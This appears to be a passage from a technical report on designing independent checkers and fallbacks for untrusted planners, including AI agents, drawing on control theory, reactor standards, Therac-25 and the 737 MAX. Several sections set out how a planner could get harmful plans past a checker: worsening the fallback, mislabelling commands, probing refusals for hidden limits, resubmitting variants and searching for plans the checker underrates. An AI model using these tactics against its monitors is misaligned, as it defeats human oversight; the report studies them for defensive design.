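Terrain is also an unusually easy hazard to handle, since it doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always right. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. When several hazards threaten at once, the fallback for one can cause another. For example, climbing away from a hill can take an aircraft into forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues compare two solutions. A single integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs much more to build. Separate systems with a priority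 order are easier to verify, but they deal with the most urgent hazard first and may let the other occur.

The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its F/A-18 Super Hornets. Naval Aviation News (2026) mentions that these aircraft may also let the system control the throttle, which the older Hornets did not. A fallback that controls the throttle could recover from some states it cannot recover from now, so the recoverable set would grow without any change to the rules.

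### Changing an action as little as possible

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot alone until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. In a passenger car, this kind of switch would give no help for long stretches and then make an emergency stop. A switch can also alternate rapidly between controllers at the boundary, which wears out the actuators. Some designs prevent this by *latching*, or keeping the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Others, including the filters mentioned earlier that compute the nearest safe command, correct the planner's action gradually.

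Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that measures how much safety margin remains. It is zero at the boundary of a safe region and positive inside, and from every state in the region at least one available action must keep it from becoming negative. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose *u* to minimise |*u* − requested *u*|, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

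The condition allows the margin to shrink no faster than *k* times its current size. If *k* is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 10 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all.

Take a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the maximum braking. A car that brakes fully needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so the margin is:

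*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The distance falls at rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration *u*. The margin therefore changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 35 metres from the obstacle, with *k* at 1 per second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so *h* is 10 metres. The limit is 8 × (10/20 − 1), or −4. If the planner requests an acceleration of +1, the filter changes it to −4, which is half of full braking. The filter would pass a request of −5 unchanged.

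| Distance to obstacle at 20 m/s | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Result of a request for +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | +6 | +1 |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 | −4 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 | −8 |

The limit equals full braking when the margin is zero. As long as the margin is not negative, the filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, so this *h* qualifies as a barrier function. A bare switch would have passed the planner's request in the first three rows and braked at 8 in the last row.

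The smallest correction the filter can make depends on the condition, and the designer sets *k*. At 35 metres, a *k* of 2 would let the car continue at a steady speed, and a *k* of 0.5 would require −6. A high *k* makes the filter behave more like a switch, while a low *k* gives a smoother ride but overrides the planner in many situations where the car could have braked later and still stopped in time.

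### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The guarantee depends on the value of *a*. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared and need 40 metres to stop. At 35 metres from the obstacle, its true margin is −5 metres and a collision is unavoidable. A filter that still assumes 8 computes a margin of +10 metres and commands moderate braking at 4. Even with full braking from that moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

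The error also causes a crash when the filter is active from much farther away. At a steady 20 metres per second, a filter with the wrong value begins to brake at 45 metres, when the car could still stop with 5 metres to spare. But it brakes gently at first, because its computed margin is 20 metres. By the time it commands harder braking than the wet brakes can deliver, the car is about 23 metres from the obstacle and needs nearly 27 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. Every command satisfied the filter's condition, so a log of them would show no violation until the car could no longer stop in time.

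A filter with the correct value of 5 would have started braking at 60 metres. The designer could use 5 on all roads to be safe, but on a dry road the filter would start braking 15 metres too early and raise more false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues suggest models that include a range of possible behaviour, so that the guarantee holds for every value in the range. This protects the car if the true value lies within that range, but the value on a patch of ice may fall outside it.

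Delay also uses up margin. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow. This is the whole margin in the dry-road example, so the designer has to subtract that distance from *h*.

### The planner's power over the default

The fallback also affects how much a planner can get past a checker, as the agenda-setter model from political science shows. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In it, one party makes a proposal that the other can only accept or reject, as when a school board asks voters to approve a budget. After a rejection, a default outcome takes effect.

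In a simple example, outcomes are points on a line, and the vetoer prefers outcomes closer to 3. If the default after a veto is 0, the vetoer accepts any proposal from 0 to 6, since each is at least as close to 3 as the default is, assuming that ties go to the proposer. A proposer who wants the highest possible number therefore proposes 6.

Now let the proposer move the default to −4 before making the proposal. Rejection would leave the vetoer 7 units from the ideal, so the vetoer accepts anything up to 10. The proposer gains 4 units although the vetoer has the same ideal and the same power to reject. For any default below the ideal, the highest acceptable proposal is:

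2 × ideal − default

If the default were 3, the vetoer would accept only 3. The proposer's advantage comes entirely from how bad the default is for the vetoer.

The model assumes that the proposer knows the vetoer's ideal and that there is only one proposal. With more than one, a vetoer who expects a better offer might reject the first. The proposer also takes a risk by worsening the default, because the vetoer might reject the proposal anyway. This risk does not deter a planner that is indifferent to the default or certain of the vetoer's response.

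The model applies directly to a checker that compares each plan with what would happen otherwise, as a person asked for approval usually does. A planner can make its plan compare more favourably without changing the fallback's code. It can drive the robot into the middle of the road, where the alternative is to freeze in traffic, and then propose a risky way out. It can run down the battery that the fallback needs. It can also wait until five minutes before a deadline to submit a plan, so that rejecting the plan means missing the deadline.

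By contrast, a checker with a fixed rule against anything above 6 blocks a proposal of 10 however bad the default is. The planner gains nothing from moving the default, but the system still ends up at −4. The operators may then face pressure to relax the rule, which would let the planner influence the outcome again, though more slowly.

The planner must therefore not control the fallback, either by changing its code or by altering the conditions it depends on. The checker has to protect those conditions too. In a spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues, the constraints cover the remaining fuel as well as the distance to another craft. For the delivery robot, the checker could block any trip that would leave too little charge to return to the kerb.

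The Simplex switch already enforces much of this rule. It passes only actions that keep the machine in the recoverable set, so the planner cannot reach a state in which the fallback no longer works. However, staying in that set guarantees only that the fallback will be safe, and a safe fallback may still keep the machine from doing its job. If a delivery robot waits at the kerb all afternoon, an operator who wants the parcels delivered may approve a worse plan to get it moving.

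In the scheme with stored escape paths, the planner may still suggest a fallback, because the monitor checks each path against fixed constraints and keeps the old path until a new one passes. The same precaution works for software. Suppose a planner proposes to delete a company's customer database before replacing it. If the checker approves the deletion and then vetoes the new database because it contains errors, the company is left without a database. The checker should block the deletion until the company has a tested backup that the planner cannot alter or delete.

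## Keeping the checker's evidence and faults separate from the planner's

A checker can have a veto that the planner cannot bypass, with a sound fallback behind it, and still let harm through because it makes its mistakes on the same plans as the planner. Suppose 1 per cent of a planner's proposals are harmful and the checker misses 1 per cent of harmful plans. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, one plan in 10,000 does harm:

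0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The checker's 1 per cent usually comes from a test in which engineers collect harmful plans and count how many it passes. In service, the checker sees only the harmful plans that this particular planner proposes, and many of those come from situations that the planner misread. A checker with similar evidence will often misread them too. If it misses half of them, one plan in 200 does harm, 50 times as many as before:

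0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The designer therefore needs the *conditional miss rate*, the share of this planner's harmful plans that the checker lets through. This rate depends on both the planner and the checker, so changing the planner can change it even if the checker stays the same.

The two rates can be far apart for the delivery robot. Suppose 40 of every 100 harmful crossings it proposes happen because low sun dazzles its camera and hides an approaching car. A checker that uses the same camera passes all 40, along with about 1 per cent of the other 60, so its conditional miss rate is about 41 per cent. Engineers who tested it on an overcast day would have recorded 1 per cent. A checker that uses the side radar, which the sun doesn't affect, keeps its miss rate near 1 per cent.

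When the planner and checker both overlook a car, the robot's log contains a proposal and an approval, just as it does for a harmless crossing. A long record of agreement may therefore mean that the planner rarely errs or that the two err together.

### The beta factor

Engineers call a single fault that disables or misleads two components meant to fail separately a *common-cause failure*. They usually measure its importance with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also takes out its twin. For two identical components that each fail with probability *q*:

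P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With *q* at 1 per cent, the first term soon dominates:

| β | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

Engineers commonly assign hardware a beta between 1 and 10 per cent, so even well-separated components are much less reliable together than independent ones would be.

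A planner and a checker are not twins, and they fail at different rates. The same reasoning still applies if *s* is the share of the planner's harmful plans that come from a cause which also misleads the checker, and *m* is the checker's miss rate on the rest:

conditional miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

If *s* is 10 per cent and *m* is 1 per cent, the conditional miss rate is 10.9 per cent. Making the checker ten times better on the unshared cases lowers that rate only to 10.1 per cent, whereas halving *s* lowers it to about 6 per cent. Once a checker is reasonably good, a designer gains more by giving it a different sensor than by refining its judgement.

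Hardware betas come largely from experience with parts that wear out or break. Software does neither, and two copies of a program make the same mistake when given the same input, so beta is 1 for a design fault. Writing a second version of the program only partly solves this. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than unrelated faults would explain, presumably because the same inputs were hard for everyone.

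Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are in digital safety systems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes software common-cause failure as an unsettled technical and regulatory issue. The NRC staff's alternative is to analyse the consequences of the failure. For the robot, this means assuming that the planner and checker have both wrongly classified the road as clear, then asking what else might prevent a collision, such as a flashing light that drivers can see from far away.

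A language model that checks plans written by another copy of itself falls between these cases. The copies sample their outputs, so they don't always make the same mistake, but they were trained on the same text and share its gaps. Nobody can work out *s* for such a pair from the block diagram.

### Rules for reactors and process plants

Nuclear plants have a control system that runs the reactor and a protection system that shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. US regulations have governed the separation between them for decades. Criterion 24 of the current text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, lets the two systems share a component only if its failure or removal from service leaves a system that still meets all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The criterion also limits connections between the systems so that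 they do not significantly impair safety.

Meeting this condition can require an extra sensor. Suppose the protection system has three temperature sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two of them read too high. The control system also uses one of the three, and that sensor sticks at a normal reading. The false reading may cause the control system to let the reactor overheat, and the protection system can then shut the reactor down only if both remaining sensors work. One more sensor failure would prevent the shutdown, and Criterion 21 forbids a design in which a single failure can disable the protection system. With a fourth sensor, three would remain, and any two of them could trigger the shutdown. The protection system would need only three sensors if the control system had its own.

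The regulation also addresses common causes in its definition of a single failure, which includes all the failures that result from one occurrence. A designer therefore cannot count a flood that disables three pumps as three unlikely events. Criterion 22 calls for diversity in how components work "to the extent practical", since different designs are less likely to share a weakness. But according to the introduction, the criteria are incomplete and leave open matters such as "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". Applicants still have to deal with these failures, without detailed requirements for how to do it.

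Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that covers safety controllers like the one in the Triton attack. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, says that keeping such a safety system separate from the plant's control system reduces common-cause failures, lets engineers change the control system without affecting the safety system, makes the safety system easier to validate and helps protect it from intruders. The separation has to cover the whole chain of sensors, logic, wiring and valves, because two separate computers are of little use if both read the same faulty gauge.

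Suppose that once every ten years, a storage tank's control system makes an error that would overfill the tank. A separate safety system closes the inlet when the level gets too high and fails one time in 100, so the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a fifth of the control errors happen because a level gauge sticks at a low reading, and the safety system uses the same gauge, it leaves the inlet open in all of those cases. The tank then overflows about once in 48 years, although every part is as reliable as before.

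Under IEC 61511, a plant may not use one device for both control and protection if its failure would cause a control error and also disable the protection against that error, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The first edition, IEC (2003), has a clause on preventing common-cause and dependent failures and another on counting the control system itself as a layer of protection. An operator who counts it this way may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however well the system performs.

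The standard does not require complete separation. In a podcast on its design clause, the consultancy Kenexis describes the text as "backpedaling" on separation as soon as it introduces the idea, and discusses safety and other functions that share a logic unit. If several functions share a valve, as on a fired heater, the valve must meet the strictest requirement of any of them. This rule is useful for software too. If a planner and a checker both depend on one map service, the designer has to verify that service as carefully as the checker.

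### The same fault with and without interlocks

Two radiation therapy machines show why separation matters when a fault occurs. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six massive overdoses that the Therac-25 gave between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in position between the beam and the patient.

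If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and switched to electrons within about eight seconds, the Therac-25's software could register only part of the correction, leaving the beam at X-ray strength with the target out of the way. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same software fault, but its independent hardware interlocks cut the beam off when the settings did not match, and the fault injured nobody. The Therac-25's designers had removed these interlocks and, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) describes, relied on the controlling computer alone for safety.

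The Therac-25 had checks, but they ran in the same program as the faults. One check confirmed the position of the turntable that carried the target, and the program skipped it whenever a one-byte counter was zero. The counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and an operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start the beam with no target in place. Testing could easily miss this fault because the check ran on the other 255 passes.

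The interlocks on the Therac-20 also hid the fault. At a clinic in Chicago, student operators who entered data in unusual orders kept blowing the machine's fuses, and a physicist there later traced this to the error that had injured patients elsewhere. Until then, the software had a good safety record because of the hardware. An operator of any checked system can similarly overrate the planner by judging it on harm done instead of on the plans it submitted. Each block is evidence of a possible fault in the planner, and someone has to investigate it before anyone removes or relaxes the checker.

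The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Leveson also cautions in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete. But the interlocks' role is in little doubt, since the same sequence of keystrokes blew a fuse on one machine and caused an overdose on the other.

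Separate hardware would not have been enough if the designers had misunderstood what the machine needed to do. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody provided for. If two teams build a planner and a checker from one specification that omits tram lines, neither component will check for trams, even if the two share no processors, sensors or code. The designer can reduce this risk by having someone else write the checker's rules from a list of possible harms instead of the planner's specification.

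Separation can also erode over time. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An interlock may still look separate on a circuit diagram, but the same kind of programming error can now disable it.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Therac-25 lacked an independent checker. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, called MCAS, with power over the controls but too little evidence to use it well. To keep the aircraft's handling acceptable near a stall, MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

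Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) gives the death toll as 189. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading. The sensor was miscalibrated, and AVweb's *Lion Air* lists the failure to detect this among the maintenance lapses. MCAS acted on the false reading and pushed the nose down repeatedly, while the pilots trimmed it back up more than 20 times.

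The aircraft had a second, working angle-of-attack sensor, and the pilots could see the nose dropping, but MCAS used neither source. In this report's terms, MCAS was a takeover rather than a veto, with the pilots in the planner's place. The privileged component was wrong, and the component it overrode was right. The privilege was incomplete because pilots could cut off the electric trim with two cockpit switches, as the crew of the same aircraft had done the day before. Boeing's safety analysis depended on crews doing this promptly. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the company followed guidance from the US aviation regulator that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and nobody had told them about MCAS.

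A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor. Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, puts the death toll at 157 and argues that the focus on the aircraft's design may obscure the need for better pilot training. The investigators also faulted the crew and the airline. But better-trained pilots would still have been compensating for MCAS's reliance on one sensor when it could have compared two.

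Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so switching MCAS off is the right response only because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A checker for an untrusted planner has to fail closed instead, blocking the planner when the checker's sensors disagree.

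### Evidence that the planner can shape

A planner that searches for high-scoring plans may find some that score well because they change the evidence the checker receives. This can happen without access to the checker's code, and without anything that should be called deception, if the search favours plans that pass the check. A miscalibrated sensor can also give the checker bad evidence, but its errors are not selected for getting plans approved.

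The planner's own description of its plan is the evidence it can most easily shape. A software agent trying to free disk space may propose a command that deletes a folder of customer invoices, and label the command "remove temporary files". A checker that relies on the label would approve the plan. The checker should instead work out the effects from the command itself, by listing the files it would delete. Similarly, the robot's checker should compute the crossing time from the route and speed that the executor will use, and ignore any estimate in the proposal.

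Some rules depend on a record of earlier crossings. If the planner keeps that record, it can leave out a crossing by mistake or because the omission helps it. The executor is better suited to keep the record because it carried out the crossings and has no score to raise. The designer also has to store the record, like the rules, where the planner cannot write.

The planner can also move a sensor without touching its output, as when it stops the robot behind a parked lorry. The radar then correctly reports that it detects no car, and the checker goes wrong if it treats "no car detected" as "no car". To apply the 9-second rule to cars travelling at 12 metres per second, it needs an unobstructed view of 108 metres of road:

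9 s × 12 m/s = 108 m

If the checker requires this view before every approval, a planner that stops the robot behind the lorry just won't get approval to cross. The requirement turns some misses into false alarms, because the robot will also wait on short streets and near bends when no car is coming. It then has to find another place to cross.

### Supervisors that receive false readings

Control theorists have studied how much false evidence a supervisor can tolerate. Discrete event systems theory, which supplied the test for whether a supervisor can block the events that matter, has a second condition, *observability*. A supervisor receives only a record of events, and two different histories can leave the same record. If the next event should be permitted after one history and forbidden after the other, no supervisor can get both cases right.

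Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, add an adversary that tampers with the record. The supervisor knows which kinds of tampering are possible but not which one it faces. Let *AP*(*w*) be the set of records that the supervisor might receive after history *w* if adversary *A* is at work. A rule is *not* observable under attack if there are two permitted histories *w* and *w*′, two possible adversaries *A* and *B*, and a next event σ such that:

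- some record belongs to both *AP*(*w*) and *BP*(*w*′)
- σ is permitted after *w*
- σ can happen after *w*′ but is forbidden there

A supervisor can provably enforce the rule with no misses or false alarms if and only if the rule is controllable and observable under attack. This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the supervisor's policy, so a planner gains nothing by learning how its checker works.

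Their main example is a computer service that should admit legitimate users and refuse an intruder, who must carry out a series of exploits to obtain valid credentials. A separate security log records each kind of exploit. One of the logs may be compromised, which means that somebody can add false entries to it or delete true ones. The supervisor counts how many logs report an exploit:

| Number of logs | Reports for a legitimate user | Reports for an intruder | Can the supervisor tell them apart? |
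|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | No |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | No, because 1 fits both |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | Yes |

If there are two logs and only one reports an exploit, an intruder may have erased the entry from the other, or the report may be a false entry that incriminates a legitimate user. With three logs, the supervisor refuses access when at least two report an exploit. Wakaiki and colleagues generalise this into a test. For every pair of possible adversaries, the designer deletes all the entries that either could tamper with and checks whether the remaining record is enough. The test uses pairs, even though only one adversary is at work, because the supervisor has to tell one adversary's tampering from another's.

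By the same reasoning, if as many as *k* logs may be compromised, the supervisor needs 2*k* + 1 of them. A designer who cares only about preventing misses can use fewer. If the robot's checker blocks whenever any sensor reports a car, *k* + 1 sensors are enough, because at least one of them is uncorrupted. But a single corrupted sensor could then hold the robot at the kerb indefinitely. The robot's third sensor therefore improves availability, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much harm a needless wait does.

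The result assumes that the designer has correctly listed what the adversary can do. The same intruder may compromise all three logs if they share a server and an administrator password, which is the common-cause problem again. The model must also contain the relevant exploits, including those nobody has discovered yet. Wakaiki and colleagues suggest representing these by their general effect, such as a program gaining administrator rights. Testing the condition takes a manageable amount of computation, but the computation needed to construct the supervisor can grow exponentially with the number of states in the system.

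Later work allows stronger adversaries. In *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Zheng, Shu and Lin (2026) analyse an attacker who can replace an observed event with any sequence from a specified list, and can also alter the supervisor's commands on their way to the machine. The result has the same form, with one condition on what the supervisor can block and another on what it can observe. The first condition reduces to ordinary controllability, but the second does not reduce to ordinary observability. To test the second, they build an automaton that tracks both the system's true state and the supervisor's estimate of it, and check whether the automaton can produce exactly the sequences the rule permits.

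When a rule fails this test, the designer needs a stricter rule. If controllability is the only requirement, there is always a single largest part of the original rule that can be enforced. But Zheng and colleagues prove that combining two rules that satisfy their observability condition can produce one that violates it. There may then be no single best rule, and the designer has to choose which harmless actions to give up. Their method finds a workable supervisor that keeps the system within the original rule, but that supervisor is not guaranteed to be the most permissive.

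### Withholding the planner's account

A planner can shape its explanation more freely than any other evidence the checker sees, particularly when the checker is a language model that reads text. A planner that has reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion will give a convincing explanation for it. One remedy is to give the checker the proposed action, the user's original request and readings from sources the planner doesn't control, but withhold the planner's reasoning and its summary of what it has done so far.

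Withholding the planner's account from the checker removes one shared cause of failure and can do so without extra computation, but it also deprives the checker of context. Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder that it created ten minutes earlier for a test. Without the agent's account, which would show that the folder is disposable, the checker sees a deletion that the user never asked for and blocks it.

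Invented counts show the trade-off for 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful:

| Evidence | Harmful plans passed (of 10) | Harmless plans blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| With the planner's account | 5 | 10 |
| Without it | 1 | 50 |

Withholding the planner's account from the checker prevents four harmful actions and causes 40 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if one harmful action does more damage than ten needless stops, which is plausible for deleting a database but less so for misnaming a file.

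A safer way to restore some of the context is to let the planner point to evidence without supplying it. The planner could attach the claim "this session created the folder at 14:02" to its deletion request, and the checker would look up the creation time in a log that the executor keeps. If the log confirms the claim, the deletion can go ahead. The planner still chooses which facts to mention, so the checker also needs its own list of questions, such as whether anyone else has since put files in the folder.

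The planner's account can also be evidence against its plan. A planner may write that it intends to switch off a test because the test keeps failing, and a checker that never reads this misses a useful warning. To keep the warning without letting the account persuade the checker to pass a plan, the designer can have the checker reach a verdict before reading the account. A "block" is final. After a "pass", the checker reads the account and may change the verdict to "block". Forensic laboratories use a related sequence, in which examiners record what they find in the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample.

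In this arrangement, the planner gains nothing by giving a persuasive account, though a bland one may still avoid a block. The checker still raises false alarms, and a person can review those that matter. That person is also a checker, and runs the same risk of being persuaded by the planner's account.

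## Limiting what the planner gains by searching for plans that pass

A checker with separate evidence misses fewer harmful plans, but it still misses some. A planner that searches through many plans can select one of these, because it may score better than every harmless plan.

### From a blocked plan to its neighbour

Suppose a software agent scores one point for every gigabyte it frees on a company's server. It compares three plans:

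| Plan | Score | Harmful? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete temporary files | 5 | No | Pass |
| B: delete all customer invoices | 9 | Yes | Block |
| C: move the older invoices to a folder that the server empties every night | 8 | Yes | Pass |

Without a checker, the agent would choose plan B. The checker blocks B because it has a rule against deleting invoices. The veto only makes the planner switch to plan C, which passes because it contains no command to delete an invoice. By the next morning, the company has still lost most of its invoices.

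C is the nearest unblocked strategy. It resembles B because the size of the invoice archive, which made B attractive, makes similar plans attractive too. If the designers add a rule against C, the planner may find another harmful plan that scores 7 and breaks neither rule. This goes on until every harmful plan that the checker misses scores less than 5. Designers can also raise the score of the harmless option. If they give the agent a safe way to free 8.5 gigabytes, such as compressing old logs, it stops choosing C even though the checker still doesn't recognise C as harmful.

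As first described, the problem arises when three conditions hold: the planner searches for anything that serves its goal, it has too many options for the designers to list, and its score does not fully capture what they value. The second condition does not hold in noughts and crosses, where designers who forbid the centre square can check each of the other eight. It does hold in chemistry, where banning one dangerous drug leaves many molecules with similar effects. New tools also give the planner new options, so rules that covered every harmful plan last year may no longer do so.

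Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s, exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel tenders at the rear. The organisers patched the rule, and Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself to preserve the fleet's agility.

### Learning the pattern behind the patches

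AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent might learn what a series of patches has in common. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they add a rule for blue vases, then red ones. The robot could infer from these rules that it should not break vases at all. Armstrong hoped that the same kind of inference might eventually produce prohibitions that nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning children.

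Current language models would probably make the vase inference easily. But several patterns fit any set of patches. After blocks on B and C, the agent could conclude that it must not destroy invoices, must not remove any record the company needs, or must avoid whatever the checker detects. The third conclusion fits the evidence perfectly and is the most useful to a planner optimizing for a high score. Armstrong saw this danger and asked whether an agent could learn the intended restrictions without simply learning to manipulate people.

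An agent can also understand a rule without acting on it. Even if the agent knows why the company objects to C, C still scores 8 and A still scores 5. Armstrong's idea is therefore more promising for the checker, which has no score to gain from a narrow reading. A checker that generalised from B to "never remove records the company needs" would catch C the first time it appeared. It would also raise some new false alarms, such as when the agent deletes a duplicate of an invoice.

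### Repeated attempts

A planner may also get a harmful plan through by making many proposals. If the checker misses each harmful proposal with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If the checker misses 1 per cent of harmful plans and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent after 10 harmful proposals, 50 per cent after 69 and 63 per cent after 100.

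These figures apply only if the checker's errors are independent from one proposal to the next, but a checker that misses the harm in one self-emptying folder will probably miss it in another. The table compares three checkers that each miss 1 per cent of harmful plans on average. In each case, the planner picks one kind of plan at random and submits 100 versions of it.

| Where the misses fall | Chance that at least one of 100 passes | Average number that pass, if any do |
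|---|---|---|
| 1% for every kind of plan | 63% | 1.6 |
| 2% for half of all kinds, none for the rest | 43% | 2.3 |
| 100% for one kind in 100, none for the rest | 1% | 100 |

Correlated errors therefore make a miss rarer but much worse, because once one plan passes, the planner can keep submitting others like it. They protect the system only while the planner keeps to one kind of plan. A planner that switches from moving files to changing backups or access rights gets another independent chance of getting a bad plan past the checker each time, and with 100 different kinds of plan the chance in the last row returns to 63 per cent.

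One remedy is to limit the planner's attempts, but the limit has to carry over from one task to the next and cover every copy of the planner. With a limit of three attempts per task, the chance that the checker passes a bad plan in any one task is about 3 per cent. Over 100 tasks, the planner can make 300 attempts, and the chance that at least one bad plan passes rises to 95 per cent.

Repeated blocks are also evidence about the planner. Suppose it pursues a harmful plan in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and the checker misses 1 per cent of harmful plans and blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones. The checker first blocks 99 harmful plans and 495 harmless ones, so one blocked plan in six is harmful. If the planner then proposes something similar each time, and the second verdict is independent of the first, the checker again blocks about 98 of the harmful plans and 25 of the harmless ones. A person who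 steps in after the second block has 123 cases to review instead of 594, and four out of five are harmful. About two harmful plans get through without human review.

False alarms can be correlated too. If the checker blocks every harmless plan that mentions a folder called "invoices_old", a second block gives the reviewer very little new information. Reviewers also get tired. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of the permission prompts from its coding agent, which suggests that escalation works only if it is rare.

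### What a refusal tells the planner

Some checkers explain why they blocked an action. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, sends the agent a short reason for the block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The reason can help an agent correct an accidental mistake, but it can also help a planner search for a plan that passes.

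Suppose the checker blocks any command that deletes more than a certain number of files, and the planner has been told only that the limit is between 1 and 1,000. If the checker includes the limit in its refusal, the planner has it after one block. If the checker returns only its verdict, the planner can halve the range with each proposal and find the limit in ten. Withholding the limit therefore slows the search but does not stop it. It is more effective when the planner is also allowed only three attempts, because three verdicts still leave about 125 possible values.

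Withholding the reasons for blocks also hinders harmless plans, because the planner has to guess what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to give the planner the reason when a block rests on a fixed rule it can safely know, such as a spending limit, and to send the reasons for other blocks only to a person. Secrecy is a poor basis for security in any case, and a checker as robust as the supervisors of Wakaiki and colleagues would lose nothing by giving its reasons.

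### The optimizer's curse

Limits on attempts apply only to plans the planner submits. A planner that can predict the checker's verdicts, perhaps because it is a copy of the same language model, can search internally and submit only the plan it expects is most likely to pass.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this kind of selection in business decisions. A decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come top when its value is overestimated.

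With three options of equal true value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler first reported an average of 0.22 for options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, but their simulation contained an error, and their *Correction* (2007) raises the figure to 0.54. For options of equal value, the average overestimate rises to about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options and 2.5 with 100.

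Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimiser expects too much from its decisions but isn't making bad ones. This is less reassuring for a checker, which compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. Suppose every version of a harmful plan has a true harm of 5, the checker's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the checker blocks anything it rates at 3 or more. A version chosen at random passes 2.3 per cent of the time. If the planner generates 100 versions with independent errors and submits the one with the lowest predicted rating, that version passes 90 per cent of the time. The pass rate rises, with no change in the checker's accuracy, because the planner submits the version whose harm the checker underestimates most.

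Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected before the analysis. Suppose true harm averages 5 and varies between plans as much as the checker's errors do. The adjustment then moves each rating halfway to 5, so a rating of 2.5 becomes 3.75, and the checker blocks the plan. The adjustment stays valid however many plans the planner searches, as long as the assumed average and spread describe the plans it generates. Both can be wrong if the planner invents a new kind of plan.

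### Turner's case against optimising a grader

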